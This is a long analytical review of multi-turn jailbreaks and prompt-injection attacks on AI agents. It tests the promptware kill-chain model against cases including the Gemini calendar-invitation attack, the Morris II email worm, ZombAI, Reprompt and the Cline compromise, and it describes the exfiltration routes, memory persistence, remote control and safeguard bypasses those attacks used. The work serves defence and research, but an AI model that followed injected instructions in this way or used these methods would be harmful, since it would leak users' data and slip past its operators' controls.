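The rising order was the best or joint best on every model, and Li and colleagues conclude that organisation contributes something beyond the amount of text. But its advantage varied by model. On the two Vicuna models, mixing the order ruined the attack, presumably because a harmful question that came too early led to a refusal. Mild questions worked just as well there as escalating ones, so escalation wasn't necessary. The order made little or no difference on Mistral and Qwen2. The rising order clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3.

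*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a similar point about timing, which it calls "phase dependency". A message that the model refuses near the start of a conversation may work later, once earlier turns have prepared for it. "Phase" here means only a position in the conversation and doesn't imply a change of tactic.

The shuffling experiment has the same limitation. It changes the order of milder and more harmful questions, so a large effect could reflect either a steady drift or distinct phases. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep the questions equally harmful and change only the order of the tactics, for instance by putting a story before or after an appeal to authority.

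Li and colleagues also varied the pace of escalation while keeping its end point fixed. Even steps did best on average. On Llama-3, a schedule with a pause and a larger last step succeeded 96% of the time, against 68% for even steps, but on Qwen2 the same schedule succeeded only 28% of the time, against 100%. The best schedule may depend on the model, but some of the differences between schedules are probably noise, because every schedule began with the same size of step and success rates on Mistral after that first step still ranged from 38% to 80%.

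Compliance also does not always last, which counts against treating it as a phase that an attacker completes. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) examines conversations in which a model complied at some point, and counts how many ended with a reply that no longer qualified as a jailbreak. For the foot-in-the-door attack, the share was between 26.5% and 37.5%, depending on the requests and the judge. For another attack it was as low as 3.9%. The attacker keeps the harmful answer even if the model later stops complying, so the reversal matters mostly when a later step needs the model to keep complying.

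### Whether escalation is a single technique

In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis classify Crescendo as "commitment", a persuasion technique within social engineering, spread over several turns. They reject the idea that it needs its own category. They count the turns as part of delivery, like the choice between an email and a web page.

This fits a steady drift better than distinct phases. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide some support for it, since the attack worked almost as well when they pasted in the conversation instead of using separate turns. But the same result makes "commitment" a doubtful explanation. If the model complied because it had already agreed to smaller requests, it should matter whether the earlier answers appear as its own, and this made almost no difference. The earlier text, whoever wrote it, seems to work mainly by making the final request look ordinary.

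PIAtlas also has trouble classifying such conversations because its annotators label each turn separately. A polite question about the previous answer may contain no appeal to commitment, so on its own it would count as a plain instruction. The technique that supposedly explains the attack would then appear in none of the labels. Conversations like the *CoFiBreak* example, with its story, argument and requested format, need several categories in any case.

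### Reading the whole conversation

When no single message gives an attack away, a detector has to look at more than one. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of them without help and 78.0% when the prompt included their list of tactics. With the list, it detected 13 attacks it had previously missed but missed two it had previously detected, and it missed 18 both times. Because all 91 conversations were attacks, a detector that always answered "jailbreak" would have scored 100%, and the test can't show how often GPT-5 would flag harmless conversations.

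GPT-5 could often tell that an attack was under way, but it was much worse at naming the tactics. In a second test it saw the whole conversation except the model's last reply, and had to identify the techniques likely to make the model comply. On average it found 22% of the correct families without the list and 26% with it. A detector that relied on recognising one phase to predict the next would need to do far better.

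Developers can also train a detector on complete conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a training set of 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks, covering eight strategies. Some break a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, and others rephrase a refused request until the model complies. One strategy places a single hostile message late in an otherwise harmless conversation. A detector can catch that message without learning anything about sequences of messages, so a good overall score wouldn't show that it recognises escalation.

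*Conf-Guard* (2026) uses a model to generate its harmless conversations, instructing it to ask clear, concise questions about a topic and never to repeat or paraphrase an earlier message. Real users often repeat themselves, particularly when they are unhappy with an answer. A detector tested on these conversations may therefore raise more false alarms in use than in testing, because rephrasing is also one of the attack strategies it should catch.

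Some defences do not rely on tactics. *TRACE* (2026) mentions one that borrows from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within safe limits, and filters conversations as their context drifts. Li and colleagues suggest updating a risk estimate with every turn, so that a monitor can intervene before the conversation ends. An attacker can get around either approach by dividing the work among separate conversations and combining the answers. To detect this, a company would have to link the conversations.

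## What happens after the model complies: reconnaissance, persistence, remote control and spread

When an agent obeys an attacker once, it can make later compliance possible, for example by saving a note that it will read again. Brodt and colleagues divide this part of an attack into five stages. The stages an attacker can reach depend mainly on how the developer built the software around the model.

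### What each stage requires

In the table below, persistence and lateral movement have two rows each, because their two forms need different things from the system.

| Stage | What happens | What the system must have |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Injected text gets the model to find out which files, tools, storage and actions are within reach | A model that can see this information and take further steps based on it |
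| Persistence through retrieval | The attacker's text stays in emails, documents or calendar entries and takes effect whenever the software fetches it | A store that outsiders can add to and the assistant searches |
| Persistence in memory | The text sits in the assistant's own long-term memory and enters every new conversation | A memory that the model can change after reading outside content |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Persistence, and access to online content that the attacker can update |
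| Lateral movement within a device | The compromised agent sets off another agent or application | Permission to call other agents or open applications |
| Lateral movement beyond the device | The attack reaches other users or other products | Messages or shared files that another assistant will read |
| Action on the objective | The assistant steals data, spends money, runs a program or does other damage | Permission to do that particular thing |

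Reconnaissance also helps when the attacker can't know which application will read the text, as with a web page that many assistants might open.

Brodt and colleagues call persistence through retrieval probabilistic and persistence in memory guaranteed. The guarantee is only that the text returns to the context window, and the model may still ignore it. But unlike an attack through retrieval, an attack through memory doesn't depend on the user asking about a related topic. *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack in which a visit to a malicious website plants a memory that stops ChatGPT from working in later chats as well. The memory stays until the user finds and deletes it. OpenAI classed this as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

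### Three conditions for stealing data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can control, and has some way to send information out. GitHub's MCP tool alone met all three, because it could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders would see them.

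If any of the conditions is missing, the theft fails however cleverly the attacker words the request. Willison had collected dozens of such attacks on commercial products, and the companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This fix works even when the model doesn't recognise the attack. Products that try to detect attacks from their wording often claim to catch about 95% of them, which Willison considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

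It is hard to block every route an agent could use to send out stolen information. An agent that can load images from the web can put the information in the address it requests, and an agent that can only show the user a link to click can put it in the link's address. People who combine tools from several suppliers can also create all three conditions, even when no single supplier has.

The conditions apply only to theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or switch on a heater needs the agent to read outside content and have the relevant tool, but doesn't need to get private data out. Memory complicates the rule because the conditions can be met in different conversations. An assistant might read a malicious page on Monday, when no private data is present, and save an instruction that takes effect on Tuesday, when the user pastes in a contract. A company that separated web browsing from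 confidential work would gain little if both shared one memory.

### A calendar invitation, stage by stage

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. They used only their own accounts. An attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop. In the best-known version, the instructions were in the title of an invitation, and the attack ended with the victim on camera.

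Gemini's design should have made this difficult. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and calls specialised agents for tasks such as calendar, email and home devices. Each agent keeps its context private, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. But the orchestrator has to read the calendar agent's output to answer a question about upcoming events, and in this attack the output included the invitation's title. The title contained an instruction to do nothing until the user's next polite reply. When that reply came, the attacker's text was already part of the conversation, and the orchestrator itself called the next agent.

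Brodt and colleagues assign the parts of this attack to their stages as follows.

| Stage | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The title enters the context window when the user asks about upcoming events |
| Privilege escalation | The title gives the assistant a new role as an opener of links |
| Reconnaissance | None |
| Persistence | The invitation stays in the calendar, where later questions can bring it back |
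| Command and control | None, since the instructions were fixed when the attacker sent the invitation |
| Lateral movement | The assistant opens Zoom, a separate application on the phone |
| Action on the objective | Zoom streams video of the user to the attacker's meeting |

Launching Zoom counts as lateral movement only in a loose sense, because Zoom did what it does for anyone who opens a meeting link and ran none of the attacker's instructions. Nassi and colleagues also describe this step as a way to gain privileges beyond those of Gemini's own agents, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of privilege escalation than to the promptware stage of that name.

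The possible effects of an invitation depended on which version of Gemini read it. In the web version, Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to delete a calendar event. In the mobile app, they opened windows and turned on a boiler through connected home devices. They could open other applications only on Android, because the attack relied on permissions that Android gives the assistant. There, they used the browser to estimate the phone's location and send out the titles of six meetings.

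Stealing the meeting titles took two invitations. One got the assistant to write the titles into a web address, and the other got it to open that address after the user said thanks. The second step depended on the first, which created the address to open. The attack also met all three of Willison's conditions, using the browser to send the data out.

The evidence for the paper's 14 attack scenarios varies. Nassi and colleagues took the one that poisons Gemini's long-term memory from Rehberger's earlier work, and they describe an email worm only as something an attacker could build. They rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse. They estimated that a combination of defences would reduce every scenario to medium risk or lower, based on their judgement of how much harder the attacks would become, but they did not test this.

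Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and had deployed its defences before the paper came out in August. It made three main changes:

- The assistant now asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, including those that involve other applications, home devices or data in Google's office software.
- Better detection of suspicious links removes them before they can carry data out.
- A classifier looks for malicious instructions in the content the assistant reads.

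The classifier acts at entry, while the confirmations and the link filter act on what the assistant does afterwards. Google reran the original attacks and many variations and reported that the defences held, but published no success rates. It listed no change to who can add events to someone's calendar. A setting determines whether invitations are added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds.

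### Spread by copying: Morris II

The calendar attack stayed on one person's devices. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) studied how an attack could spread between people whose email assistants write messages for them. The worm, Morris II, is named after one that spread across the internet in 1988. It needs assistants that store incoming mail automatically, search the stored mail when they draft a message, and write to people who use the same kind of assistant.

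The email alone can cover entry, persistence, spread and data theft. It contains a role-play jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and an instruction to add private information from other emails. When the recipient later asks the assistant for a draft, the assistant may retrieve the email and follow its instructions. If the recipient sends the draft, the next person's archive contains a copy of the email.

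Cohen and colleagues tested the worm in an email program they built themselves, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose email became public. When the assistant answered an email or expanded a draft with 20 retrieved emails in its context window, it retrieved the worm, copied it and leaked information in about 20% of cases. It did so less often when it had only a subject line to work from.

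That 20% rate would probably be much lower in a real mailbox. Each test archive held about 100 emails and the system retrieved 20 of them, so even random retrieval would have included the worm about a fifth of the time. If the model then copied the worm every time, that would explain the whole rate. In an archive of 10,000 messages, 20 emails are only 0.2%, so the worm would have to match the topic of the new message far more closely to be retrieved.

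The worm's wording affected how often the software retrieved it, and therefore how often it could spread. When the software fetched 70% of the archive, it retrieved a version that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time and a version that opened with general greetings 19.5% of the time. Whether the worm can spread this way at all depends on the assistant's design.

The worm copied itself more reliably than it was retrieved. Cohen and colleagues simulated chains of 20 employees and put the worm in the context window at each step, so that retrieval could not fail. The worm both copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh person, but the success rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. In a real chain, users would also have to miss the copied text and stolen details, which are visible in the draft.

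The worm sends the victim's secrets to whoever the victim was already writing to, not to the attacker, because the email program chooses the recipient and the model writes only the text. This can embarrass people, but it is little use to the attacker. The assistant had access to private data, read hostile content and could send information out, yet the attacker got nothing back. Willison's third condition therefore has to mean a channel the attacker can read.

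Copying also makes the worm easy to recognise. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that compares each draft with the emails the model had just read. In their main test it caught every copy and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. It did worse on Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as Secretary of State, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Cohen and colleagues describe the worm as "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this means only that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. It adds that Cohen's study shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a later attack that copies itself from agent to agent in a much larger system, where the agents mistake the attacker's instructions for legitimate messages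 about coordinating their work.

### Remote control: ZombAI and Reprompt

In Morris II, the attacker does nothing after sending the first email, whereas command and control lets the attacker keep changing what the compromised assistant does. Brodt and colleagues find only two attacks in their survey that achieve this through prompts alone, and they date the earlier one to October 2024. Greshake (2023), in slides for the Black Hat security conference, had already described fetching instructions from a server and persisting by infecting a model's memory, and listed networks of remotely controlled models among future attacks.

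The 2024 case is ZombAI, which Rehberger demonstrated against ChatGPT. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the attack began when someone used ChatGPT to open a malicious page on GitHub. The page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory that made it return to GitHub for new orders when a conversation started. Rehberger could then change the orders by posting new text. In the demonstration, he planted false memories about the user, then had ChatGPT draw a picture based on them.

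Getting data out took more work. OpenAI limited which websites ChatGPT could open. GitHub was permitted and could deliver instructions, but anything ChatGPT sent there would appear only in logs that Rehberger couldn't read. He had to find another permitted site, a cloud storage service that shows account holders the requests they receive. Because commands and stolen data used separate channels, blocking the storage service would have stopped that theft but left the remote control working.

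Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early October 2024. He recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory and stop using tools automatically once it has read untrusted content. Either measure would have interrupted the attack between entry and persistence.

Reprompt, an attack from January 2026, worked against the personal version of Microsoft Copilot and needed no long-term memory. Varonis, the security company that found it, reports in *Reprompt* that the victim only had to click a genuine Microsoft link. The link filled in Copilot's message box and submitted the text as if the user had typed it. Copilot then contacted the attacker's server, which sent back requests for one piece of information after another, even after the user closed the chat. A safeguard against leaks checked only the first web request, so later ones got through. Microsoft has since patched the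 flaw.

The server could choose each question based on earlier answers. If the answers showed that the victim worked in a particular industry, for example, it could ask for more sensitive details about that work. This looks a lot like reconnaissance, but Brodt and colleagues record no reconnaissance, presumably because the attacker's server chose the questions and they were about the user, not the application. Varonis found that the opening prompt gave no indication of what the attacker would eventually take, so the server's role matters for detection.

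The two attacks also differed in persistence. ZombAI's instruction could last until the user deleted it, while Reprompt depended on a session that was still active. One of Brodt and colleagues' descriptions suggests that persistence has to outlast a session. If so, Reprompt is a counterexample to their rule that remote control needs persistence.

### Whether a poisoned document is persistence

The calendar study and the promptware survey share an author, Nassi, but classify the same invitation differently. The 2025 study calls the invitation's effect on the assistant transient and treats only poisoned memory as permanent. The 2026 survey counts the invitation as persistence because it stays in the calendar and can affect the assistant again. Both descriptions are accurate because the study is describing the assistant's state, while the survey is describing the attacker's text.

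The calendar attack on Gemini is better described as repeated entry than as persistence, because the invitation, like the Jira ticket in the attack on Cursor, was in storage before the model read it. If the user deleted the invitation, the next conversation with Gemini would start without the attacker's instructions. Deleting ZombAI's web page would cut off the attacker's orders, but the instruction to look for them would remain in ChatGPT's memory. If the calendar attack is classed as repeated entry, it covers four of the seven promptware stages instead of five.

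Morris II is harder to classify. The worm is in the first victim's archive because the attacker sent it, as with the invitation, but it is in the second victim's archive because a compromised assistant copied it. That copy is a new entry into the second victim's system and also how the worm survives. Cohen and colleagues count an email program as infected as soon as the message is in its archive, even if the assistant never retrieves it. In the promptware chain, initial access to that assistant would not yet be complete.

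The choice of word affects which defence looks sufficient. Asking the user to approve new memories would block ZombAI's foothold but not an attack through a calendar entry, because the assistant never saved the entry as a memory. A defender against stored invitations and emails has to either control who can add them to the store or check them each time the assistant fetches them.

### When ordinary malware takes over

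An agent that can run programs can also install conventional malware, as happened in Rehberger's 2024 attack on Claude and in a later one on Devin, an AI software engineer. In both cases the malware opened its own connection to the attacker. Brodt and colleagues treat running the malware as the final stage of the promptware chain and add that it may start a new, conventional kill chain.

A practical test is whether switching off the victim's assistant would stop the attack. This would have stopped ZombAI, because ChatGPT itself fetched and carried out each order. In the attack on the computer that Claude was operating, the malware would have remained, so the language-model part of the attack was over by then. A defender would need the usual tools against intruders, and the promptware chain's countermeasures for persistence and remote control would no longer apply.

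Some attacks mix the two kinds, with no clear point where one ends and the other begins. SearchLeak, which Dolev Taler of Varonis described in 2026, entered the business version of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a link, much as Reprompt had entered the personal one. It combined the injected prompt with two conventional web flaws to steal emails, security codes and files. The attack needed both the assistant and the web flaws, so fixing the flaws could stop it even if Copilot still followed the prompt.

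A language model can also be used throughout an attack that falls outside the promptware chain. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a model to plan its attack on each new machine. In tests, the worm used public warnings to exploit three software flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended. The attacker controls the model from the start, so the attack doesn't require injecting a prompt or overcoming a victim's assistant, and a computer without an assistant can also be vulnerable.

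## Do documented attacks follow the sequence?

The attacks on Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot each included several promptware stages, but a few cases can't show what attacks are usually like. The broadest evidence comes from Brodt and colleagues, who recorded the stages of 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026. They conclude that attacks have lengthened from two or three stages to four or more. Their paper gives conflicting totals for attacks with at least four stages: "at least" 21 in the abstract, "at least" 15 in the introduction, and 22 when the entries in the tables are added up.

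### Counting the stages again

Recounting attack by attack gives 22. The introduction's figure of 15 matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone, so it is probably a subtotal presented as the total.

| Stages recorded | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Entry, final action | 3 |
| Entry, escalation, final action | 11 |
| Entry, escalation, persistence, final action | 9 |
| Entry, escalation, lateral movement, final action | 4 |
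| Entry, escalation, persistence, lateral movement, final action | 6 |
| Entry, escalation, persistence, command and control, final action | 2 |
| Entry, escalation, reconnaissance, lateral movement, final action | 1 |

Entry appears in 36 attacks, escalation in 33, reconnaissance in 1, persistence in 17, command and control in 2, lateral movement in 11 and an action on the objective in 36. No attack has more than five stages.

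Entry and the final action are present almost by definition, because an attack that never got in or achieved nothing would be unlikely to make the list. Only the three shortest attacks lack escalation. An attack therefore has four or more stages exactly when it persisted or spread, so the 22 of 36 attacks that reached four stages are simply those that persisted or spread. In the most common pattern, the attacker did neither, but got in, overcame something that Brodt and colleagues count as a barrier, and did the damage.

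### How much depends on the labels

The escalation column includes labels as different as role-play and automatic retrieval, so the totals depend on which of them count as a stage. They also depend on what counts as persistence. In nine of the 17 cases, persistence consists of stored emails, invitations or documents that an assistant may fetch later, which is arguably repeated entry. The next table shows how many attacks still have four or more stages under different counting rules.

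| Rule | All 36 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 22 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Escalation means only role-play, semantic bypass or instruction override | 14 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Escalation means only role-play or semantic bypass | 9 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Escalation as published, but content awaiting retrieval is not persistence | 17 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
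| Escalation means only role-play or semantic bypass, and content awaiting retrieval is not persistence | 6 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |

The count drops from 22 to 9 because the narrow definition of escalation removes a stage from nearly every attack. All 13 attacks with four stages fall to three, so only the nine that had five stages remain in the count.

Instruction override is arguably the injection itself rather than a later step, which favours the rule that gives the lower figure. But some of the 12 attacks labelled "control bypass" may have overcome a real refusal that the label doesn't describe, and counting those would raise the total. A fair total is probably between 9 and 22, but the table doesn't contain enough detail to narrow the range.

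Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a security company's review of the first version of the promptware survey, asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way. The survey and the calendar study classify the same invitation differently, which gives some reason to doubt it. Kodem also objected that some of the evidence came from news reports and blog posts, and wanted each case labelled with the quality of its source. The survey's second version still cites a news article as its source for the Freysa theft.

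### Whether attacks have become longer

Brodt and colleagues divide the attacks into early, expansion and maturation periods. None of the three attacks from 2023 reached four stages. The contrast with later years is clear, but it depends on very few cases.

After that the growth is slight, from an average of 3.75 stages per attack in 2024 to 3.95 from 2025 on. If the 22 longer attacks were distributed at random among the 33 from these two periods, 2024 would get seven or fewer of them about 35% of the time, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. If instruction override counts as escalation but the vaguer labels are excluded, the share of longer attacks falls from 50% to 38%.

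Any real growth could also have come from changes in the products, because new memory and tools make new stages possible. Brodt and colleagues observe that targets shifted as applications gained permissions. None of the 2024 attacks in their table targeted a coding assistant, compared with seven of the 21 later ones.

Comparing attacks on the same kind of product gives a rough test of this explanation. Attacks on workplace assistants averaged 4.0 stages in 2024 and 4.2 afterwards. Attacks on AI browsers and search tools averaged 3.5 stages in both periods. Each group contains only two to six attacks, so the averages are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that attackers were getting further against similar targets.

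If changes in the products explain the growth, the growth still matters to anyone who runs those products. Giving an assistant memory exposes it to longer attacks, but a company whose assistant has neither memory nor tools would have no reason to expect longer attacks just because a year has passed.

What researchers choose to demonstrate also matters. Most of the 36 attacks are demonstrations by academics and security companies, not crimes, and researchers who want to show how far an attack can go will build longer attacks than someone who only wants a chatbot's customer records. According to the paper's references, Rehberger produced 12 of the 36, and one of his posts from August 2025 has "AI kill chain" in its title. Nassi co-wrote the studies behind three of the nine five-stage attacks, including the only one with reconnaissance.

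Brodt and colleagues also chose the cases because they were prominent. In 2023, getting a search assistant to follow instructions on a web page was newsworthy. By 2025 a researcher probably had to show something more elaborate to attract attention, and simple attacks may have continued in large numbers unreported. The attacks in the table could therefore become more elaborate over time even if the typical attack had stayed the same.

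### Which stages occurred, and when

The table records which stages each attack included but not their order, so an attack that persisted before it entered the context window, as the one on Cursor did, looks the same as one that persisted afterwards. Brodt and colleagues describe only two of the 36 attacks step by step, the calendar invitation and ZombAI.

In the table, six of the 17 attacks that persisted also spread (35%), compared with five of the 19 that did not persist (26%). Persistence therefore gives little indication of whether an attack will spread, although a defender who assumed that the stages occur in order might expect persistence to be a warning sign.

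The two attacks with command and control also had persistence, as the promptware model requires. But persistence is common enough in the collection that two attacks picked at random would both have it about 22% of the time.

### What real incidents looked like as text

An attack can have many stages and still use very simple text. Damianakis and Psounis sorted 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 by how the attackers constructed the injected text. None needed more than three of the six PIAtlas classes.

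| Class | Incidents, of 13 | With documented variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 13 | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 5 | 6 |
| Social engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 2 | 2 |
| Output coercion | 2 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 1 | 2 |

This comes to about 1.9 classes per incident, the same as in the benchmark templates and well below the 3.3 in the email contest. Contestants knew which detectors they had to get past. Many of the disclosed attacks may have faced no comparable defense, so a plain instruction would have been enough.

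Two of the incidents used scenario framing and at most two used obfuscation, so at most two used both, in either order.

One attack on GitHub Copilot appears in both collections. Brodt and colleagues record four stages for it, ending with the attacker running programs on the developer's machine. The injected text was a plain instruction in a source code comment, though a documented variant used invisible characters. An attack on Slack's AI assistant also has four stages, and its injected text combined a statement with a fake error message.

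Damianakis and Psounis found that many of the attacks succeeded because of how instructions or data were delivered. For example, attackers hid instructions in HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display, or sent data out through the address of an image. They caution that the set of incidents is small and includes disproportionately many systems with tools. A collection of jailbroken chatbots would presumably include more attacks that use stories.

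### Injections on the open web

Demonstrations show which attacks are possible, but not what attackers do outside research. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion URLs, or roughly one page in 124,000.

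The websites' own operators, not intruders, had written 80.6% of these, often to disrupt AI programs that collect text or to forbid them from reusing it. Users had written only 1.8%, for example in forum comments. The rest were in material such as job advertisements that other people had posted on a platform.

Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They then sorted the texts by purpose, and a text could have more than one purpose.

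| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI programs that pose as people or ignore a site's rules | 3,096 |
| Unclear, beyond replacing the model's task | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtaining secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

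They derived these categories from the texts themselves, and none covers saving an instruction in memory, fetching new orders or copying the text to other systems. Almost all the texts they found were meant to produce a single immediate effect, which is very different from the promptware chain. However, someone planting an injection to steal data might write it so that a search like this one would miss it.

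The search method limits other conclusions too. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, many of them variations on the command to ignore earlier instructions, which helps explain why 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task. Jailbreak-like wording appeared in 43% of all the injections, often in the same texts as attempts to replace the task. The method can miss injections that are obfuscated or not in English, so the scan provides no useful estimate of how often attackers use obfuscation.

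The injections rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time in other formats. Some injections in the longer formats failed because the page didn't fit in the model's context window. These rates apply to summaries, not to agents with tools.

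Of the pages in the study that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. In their promptware coding, Brodt and colleagues count an email that waits in an archive as persistence but record none for the early attacks through web pages, although a page that stays online for a year seems just as lasting.

Google searched the same archive for known injection patterns and reported the results in April 2026. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands. The other injections included pranks and attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business. The few attempts at theft were crude, and one was evidently a website owner's experiment. Google concluded that attackers had not yet adopted the published research at scale, but noted that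 the archive leaves out most social media.

More serious attempts have appeared since. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) relays figures from another company, Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. The rise could reflect more attacks, more agents in use, or more sensitive detectors. Check Point also described attackers planting configuration files that agents load in later sessions, which would be an example of persistence outside a demonstration.

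### The attack on Cline

One real attack in February 2026 did have a long series of steps. It targeted Cline, an open-source coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort incoming reports on GitHub. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan described how someone could take over the process by injecting a prompt. On 17 February an unknown person released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines.

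According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), people downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was removed. The number of machines may have been lower, since one machine can download a package more than once.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the entry to a GitHub report whose title contained an injection. Rescana, a security company, describes the steps that followed, and the table compares them with the promptware stages.

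| What the attacker did | Means | Promptware stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found a working attack | Khan's test repository, according to Khan | None, because it happened before entry |
| Got the text in front of the agent | Title of a report on GitHub | Initial access |
| Ran code in the sorting process | The agent followed the title | Action on objective |
| Reached the process that releases new versions | Tampered files in a shared build cache | None |
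| Stole the token for publishing packages | The compromised release process | None |
| Released the altered version | The stolen token | None |
| Put OpenClaw on users' machines | A script that ran during installation | None |

The attack on Cline relied on the prompt only at the start, and the much longer remainder ran through ordinary build software. Since the promptware chain ends once the attacker's code is running, the attack had two promptware stages, or three if the agent first had to be jailbroken. The agent could already run code, so a jailbreak may not have been necessary.

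The attacker escalated privileges in the traditional sense, moving from a process that sorted reports to one that could publish software. But this happened after the code had run and involved no language model. The attacker searched for a working method before entry, which is where NVIDIA's chain and the 2011 kill chain would put that step. The older model for networks describes this attack better than the promptware chain does.

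The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, lists Cline's own account of the unauthorised release, but also a report that calls the cache tampering "suspected". According to Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said he had tested the attack only on a copy of the project and that "a different actor" had found the test and used it against Cline.

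### Whether malware is the right comparison

The attack on Cline also bears on Kodem's objection to the word "promptware". Kodem argues that the comparison with malware is overstated because a prompt isn't an executable program, often persists only by chance, spreads through the way people and software work together, and can do only as much damage as permissions allow. Kodem would call these attacks exploits of agentic applications.

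Some of these differences are smaller than they sound. Malware can be a script instead of a compiled program, and what it can do also depends on the permissions of the account it runs under. Morris II copied itself, although a person had to send each email. Brodt and colleagues compare promptware most closely with script injection, where an attacker gets an application to run code. Their revised description of promptware as a way of executing malware is easier to defend than calling every such prompt malware.

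Kodem's practical point is stronger. People usually deal with malware by finding and removing the bad file. In the Cline case, the attack started with text in the title of a report and ended by installing a legitimate open-source program on people's machines, so a scanner for malicious files might have flagged neither. The main weakness was that an agent reading strangers' reports could run code in a place connected to the release process.

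The Cline attack fits Kodem's account well, although Kodem sells software that enforces limits on agents and so has an interest in drawing attention to those limits. The comparison with malware still helps explain that an injection can lead to theft or remote control, but it does little to identify which permissions made this possible.

### What would count against a phased model

A phased model makes different claims depending on what its authors mean by a phase, and different data could refute each one.

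| Claim | Data needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The stages have a usual order | Timestamped logs of complete attacks | The supposedly later stage comes first about half the time |
| A particular stage is necessary | Attacks on systems where that stage is impossible | The attacks do the same damage without it |
| One stage gives warning of another | Logs of attacks with and without the earlier stage | The later stage is equally common in both groups |
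| Attacks are becoming longer | Representative samples of attacks from different years on products with similar tools and memory | The average length stays the same or falls |

Of the 36 attacks, 14 did damage without persistence or spread, so neither is necessary for damage. Brodt and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but they do claim that attacks have lengthened. Testing this properly would require a sample of attacks that weren't chosen for prominence, and at least two people to label the stages separately, preferably without knowing the attacks' dates.

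Estimating how likely an attack is to get from one stage to the next would require data on failed attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose 1,000 injections reach an assistant, 100 get it to obey, and 5 lead to a saved instruction. A defender could see from those numbers where most attacks stop. A collection of successful demonstrations can't show this, even if it is perfectly labelled, because it leaves out the attacks that failed.

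## Does breaking one link stop the attack?

A few researchers have followed injections through a system and recorded where each one stopped. Their experiments also test whether a defender only has to succeed once to stop an attack, which is the main promise of a kill chain.

The argument for that promise goes back to the 2011 model for networks and has three premises:

1. Each later stage of an attack needs the earlier ones.
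2. The defender has a measure that blocks one of those stages.
3. The attacker has no way around the blocked stage.

If all three premises hold, reliably blocking one stage is enough to stop the attack. For prompt-based attacks, the first premise is only partly true, since many attacks do damage without persisting or spreading. The other two depend on the system. Few defences block anything completely, so it helps to restate the argument in terms of probabilities.

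### Multiplying the pass rates

For an attack that has to go through four stages, the chance of success is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

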